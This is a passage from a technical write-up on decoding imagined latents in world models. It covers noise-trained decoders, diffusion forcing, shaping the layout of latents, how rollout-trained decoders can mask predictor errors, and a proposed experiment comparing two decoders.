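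This kind of noise has no preferred direction, so the decoder can't learn the predictor's systematic errors from it. If the true state is (0.4, 0) and the predictor returns (0.9, 0), the noise-trained decoder draws 0.87, so the mistake stays visible. But its picture of (0.4, 3) doesn't show that the state is unusual, and the reward head in the earlier example gives that state a large penalty.

Zheng and colleagues' image generator, whose decoder was trained with added noise, reached a Fréchet Inception distance (FID) of 1.51 without guidance on 256 × 256 images. FID compares feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The system also has a wider generator and a different noise schedule, so the score doesn't measure what the decoder's noise training contributed. Real prediction errors also differ from random noise because they are often correlated across a picture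 and can grow with each step. A decoder trained on small random disturbances may still fail on a large, structured one.

### Improving the latents that the decoder receives

Most recent work on long rollouts leaves the decoder unchanged and tries to make the imagined latents closer to the correct ones, or at least to ones seen in training.

In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) built a world model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. They trained the decoder on encoded frames, without noise or rollouts, and then trained a diffusion model to generate the next latent from the previous ones. Instead of teacher forcing, they used diffusion forcing, which adds an independent random amount of noise to each frame in a training clip, so the diffusion model learns to continue from imperfect earlier frames.

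Hu and colleagues found that four seconds into a rollout, the decoded frames had an FID of 10.7 with diffusion forcing and 32.5 with teacher forcing. Over five minutes, the teacher-forced model stayed about ten times worse. Both models used the same decoder, so the difference comes from the predictor. They also tried adding noise to the past latents while the model was running, which kept the rollouts from collapsing with one autoencoder but made no difference with two others.

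The encoder also affected rollout quality. Training the encoder from scratch gave more accurate reconstructions than using a frozen pretrained vision model (32.2 against 29.7 decibels), but worse rollouts (an FID of 22.5 against 10.7). The team attributes the difference in rollouts to the pretrained encoder's smoothness. It gives similar states similar latents, they argue, so a slightly wrong prediction is still a valid latent that the model can handle.

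If that explanation is right, the encoder keeps rollouts on the encoded set but doesn't keep them accurate. FID compares whole populations of pictures, so a rollout that settles into a familiar but wrong position scores as well as a correct one. In Hu and colleagues' results, FID stopped improving beyond about 50 hours of training data, while a separate measure of whether the video obeyed the players' commands continued to rise.

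*SkipWorld* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor for robot navigation by feeding each predicted latent back as input, as V-JEPA 2-AC does for two steps. The decoder comes from a pretrained VAE. With this training, the average error of the planned trajectories across four datasets fell from 3.33 to 3.26, about 2 per cent. A separate change to the planner, which screens candidates with a faster model and re-examines the best, brought it down to 3.19.

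Unusually, this system uses its decoder for planning. The planner decodes the last imagined latent of each candidate plan and measures how different the picture looks from the goal image, so a decoding error can change which plan the robot follows. Training the predictor makes the VAE's decoder more accurate on imagined latents only by bringing those latents closer to encoded ones.

**Making latents easier to predict.** Autoencoders trained only to reconstruct have no reason to produce latents that follow a simple course over time. The method in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* trains the autoencoder on a weighted sum,

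(1 − λ)·(reconstruction loss) + λ·(temporal loss).

One temporal loss measures how well a small network predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action, and another measures how well a network infers the action from two consecutive latents. In a synthetic test, each observation had two numbers that followed the actions and 100 numbers of fresh noise. Compared with reconstruction alone, the combined loss cut the error in predicting the next latent almost 50-fold, with nearly the same reconstruction quality.

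On video of real robots, the best versions reduced latent prediction error by 33 to 80 per cent. Errors in the decoded frames were 15 to 24 per cent lower in unfamiliar scenes and over long horizons. Part of that gain comes from changing the decoder to take a past frame along with the latent. During a rollout, this is the real frame the rollout started from.

The extra starting frame makes the decoder's pictures harder to interpret, because the decoder can copy the table, the background and any stationary object from it. These can then be correct even if the predicted latent has lost them. This does no harm when a researcher is judging a rollout by its outcome, and it can help. To find out what the latent holds, the researcher could decode it with a starting frame from another scene. Anything that remains from the original scene must come from the latent.

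**Shaping the layout of the latents.** Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, studied fixed mazes and a fixed Minecraft map, where each series of actions has exactly one correct outcome. They first gave a predictor the agent's true position and direction instead of learned latents. Its decoded rollouts stayed almost error-free throughout the 63-step test, while the same architecture with a standard VAE soon went wrong. The predictor could therefore learn the mazes' dynamics when its input had the right structure.

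A standard VAE gives similar latents to places that look alike, such as two distant walls of the same colour. In long rollouts the predictor jumped between such places, and the video sometimes stayed on one coloured wall for thousands of frames. Each frame was still a plausible view of the maze, so the decoder was drawing clean pictures of wrong latents.

Xia and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the autoencoder's loss. The first is the average distance between latents from the same short stretch of movement, which pulls neighbouring moments together. The second is

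log of the average of exp(−2‖p_i − p_j‖²),

where p_i and p_j are latents from different recordings, passed through a linear layer and rescaled to length 1. Two identical vectors contribute 1 to the average and two opposite ones contribute exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so this term spreads unrelated latents out. The encoder also receives several recent frames, since a single view of a pink wall cannot show which pink wall it is.

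A probe read position and direction from the latents with less error, which fell from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze and from 0.106 to 0.058 in the large one. Decoded rollouts stayed closer to the truth with three different predictors. They still lost fine detail, particularly in Minecraft, and the gap to the model with true positions remained large.

### How a decoder learns to correct the predictor

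These methods change the latents but not the decoder's target, which is still the frame that each encoded latent came from. Training on rollouts adds a second target, the true frame at the predicted time step. The decoder can then learn to correct the predictor's systematic errors, as the earlier decoder D(z) = z1 − 0.6·z2 did.

What it learns depends on whether it can tell imagined latents from encoded ones. Consider one particular vector z, and suppose that encoded latents fall there with density p and imagined ones with density q. Let o_E be the frame that encodes to z, and let m be the average of the true frames in all the rollouts that reach z. The squared-error loss at that point is

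p·‖D(z) − o_E‖² + λq·‖D(z) − m‖²,

and the picture that minimises it is

D(z) = (p·o_E + λq·m) / (p + λq).

Suppose the Push-T predictor always predicts half the block's true rotation, so when the block turns 40 degrees the imagined latent shows 20. If the predictor's output is exactly the encoding of a block at 20 degrees, the two targets conflict. With p = q and λ = 0.3, the best picture is 77 per cent the frame at 20 degrees and 23 per cent the frame at 40. A viewer would see a solid block with a faint second one across it. The faint block misrepresents the latent, but it does show that something is wrong.

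Now suppose the predictor's outputs also have some small feature that encodings never have, as off-distribution latents do. Then p is 0 at those points, and the best picture is m, a sharp block at 40 degrees, even though the planner may still treat the latent as a block at about 20 degrees. The better a decoder can distinguish imagined latents from encodings, the more of the predictor's error its pictures can hide.

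Irregular errors blur the picture instead. If the predictor sometimes turns the block too far and sometimes not far enough, m is an average over several true angles. The blur is a fair sign of how uncertain the prediction is. Rollout training can therefore make pictures of unreliable latents less sharp, whereas a noise-free decoder trained on real frames would not.

The risk is greatest when the rest of the model is frozen, as it is for a post-hoc JEPA decoder, because then only the decoder can reduce the loss. In Shah and Shrestha's method the predictor learns as well, and two of the other loss terms pull its outputs towards the encoded latents. A predictor that learned to turn the block 40 degrees would satisfy every term, while a decoder that corrected the predictor's error would satisfy only some. Their result with two decoders supports this. A decoder that never trained on long rollouts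 achieved most of the improvement, so most of it did not come from the decoder learning to correct errors.

The corrections a decoder learns also depend on the rollouts used in training. Suppose those rollouts follow recorded actions, for which the predictor halves every turn, so the decoder learns to double them. A planner may then find an unusual push whose turn the predictor gets right or overestimates. The decoder would still double the turn and draw the block rotated too far. Retraining the predictor would cause a similar problem, because the decoder would still correct errors that the new predictor no longer makes.

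One way to avoid learning corrections is to change the target. Hu and colleagues already train their decoder partly by encoding its pictures again and comparing the features with those of the original frame. They do this only for encoded latents. For a rollout, the corresponding loss would be

‖E(D(ẑ_k)) − ẑ_k‖²,

the square of the round-trip residual. It uses no true frame, so there is nothing from which to learn a correction, and in the Push-T example it would favour a picture of a block at 20 degrees. It has its own weakness. If ẑ_k lies outside what the encoder can produce, no picture reaches zero loss, and the decoder could come to draw odd textures that happen to move the encoder's output in the right direction. Combining it with ordinary reconstruction of real frames would limit this, but the combination would need testing.

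### An experiment with two decoders

Measuring the trade-off between the two kinds of fidelity requires one frozen world model, so that every decoder gets the same latents, and a simulator such as Push-T, where the true state is known.

Decoder A trains only on encoded latents. Decoder B starts as a copy of A, then trains on both encoded latents and rollouts, while A continues on encoded latents for the same number of steps. Both decoders then render the same held-out rollouts, and each picture is scored against two references.

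A researcher can measure fidelity to the world by comparing the decoder's picture with the frame that the simulator actually produced. Measuring fidelity to the latent requires a picture of what the latent represents for the model. To find one, the researcher could render many block positions and angles in the simulator, encode the pictures, and take the one whose encoding is nearest to ẑ_k. This is reasonable if the nearest encoding is close to ẑ_k. If it isn't, the researcher can get a more direct answer by giving the planner ẑ_k as its goal, letting it move the block until the latent distance stops falling, and recording where the block ends up.

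| B's error against the true frame, compared with A's | B's error against the picture of what the latent means, compared with A's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | B draws unfamiliar latents better |
| Lower | Higher | B has learned to correct the predictor |
| About equal | About equal | A already drew these latents as well as B |
| Higher | Higher | Rollout training has damaged the decoder |

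In the Push-T example, A would draw the block at 20 degrees, B would draw it at 40, and the planner would push it to 20. B's error would be lower on the first measure and higher on the second.

Planting an error of known size would test whether the experiment can detect a correction. In each training frame, the imagined latent would be replaced with the encoding of the block turned 10 degrees too little, plus a small fixed vector that no encoding contains. If B draws the block in its true position, it has learned the full correction. Without the fixed vector, B should draw a faint second block, because it can no longer distinguish the altered latents from ordinary encodings.

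Parts of the comparison would take little extra work. Shah and Shrestha's two-decoder models have one decoder for encoded latents and one for rollouts that share a predictor, so decoding each rollout with both needs no new training. Caselli and colleagues trained their decoder on encoded latents before adding predicted ones. A copy saved between the two stages could serve as decoder A, provided it was then trained for as many further steps as the final decoder.

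Keeping both decoders would also be useful after the experiment. Where A and B draw nearly the same picture for an imagined latent, a person can look at either one. Where they differ, either A is misdrawing an unfamiliar latent or B is masking the predictor's error. Encoding both pictures again gives a first indication of which. If A's picture encodes to almost exactly ẑ_k and B's encodes to a different state, B is probably showing what the predictor should have predicted.
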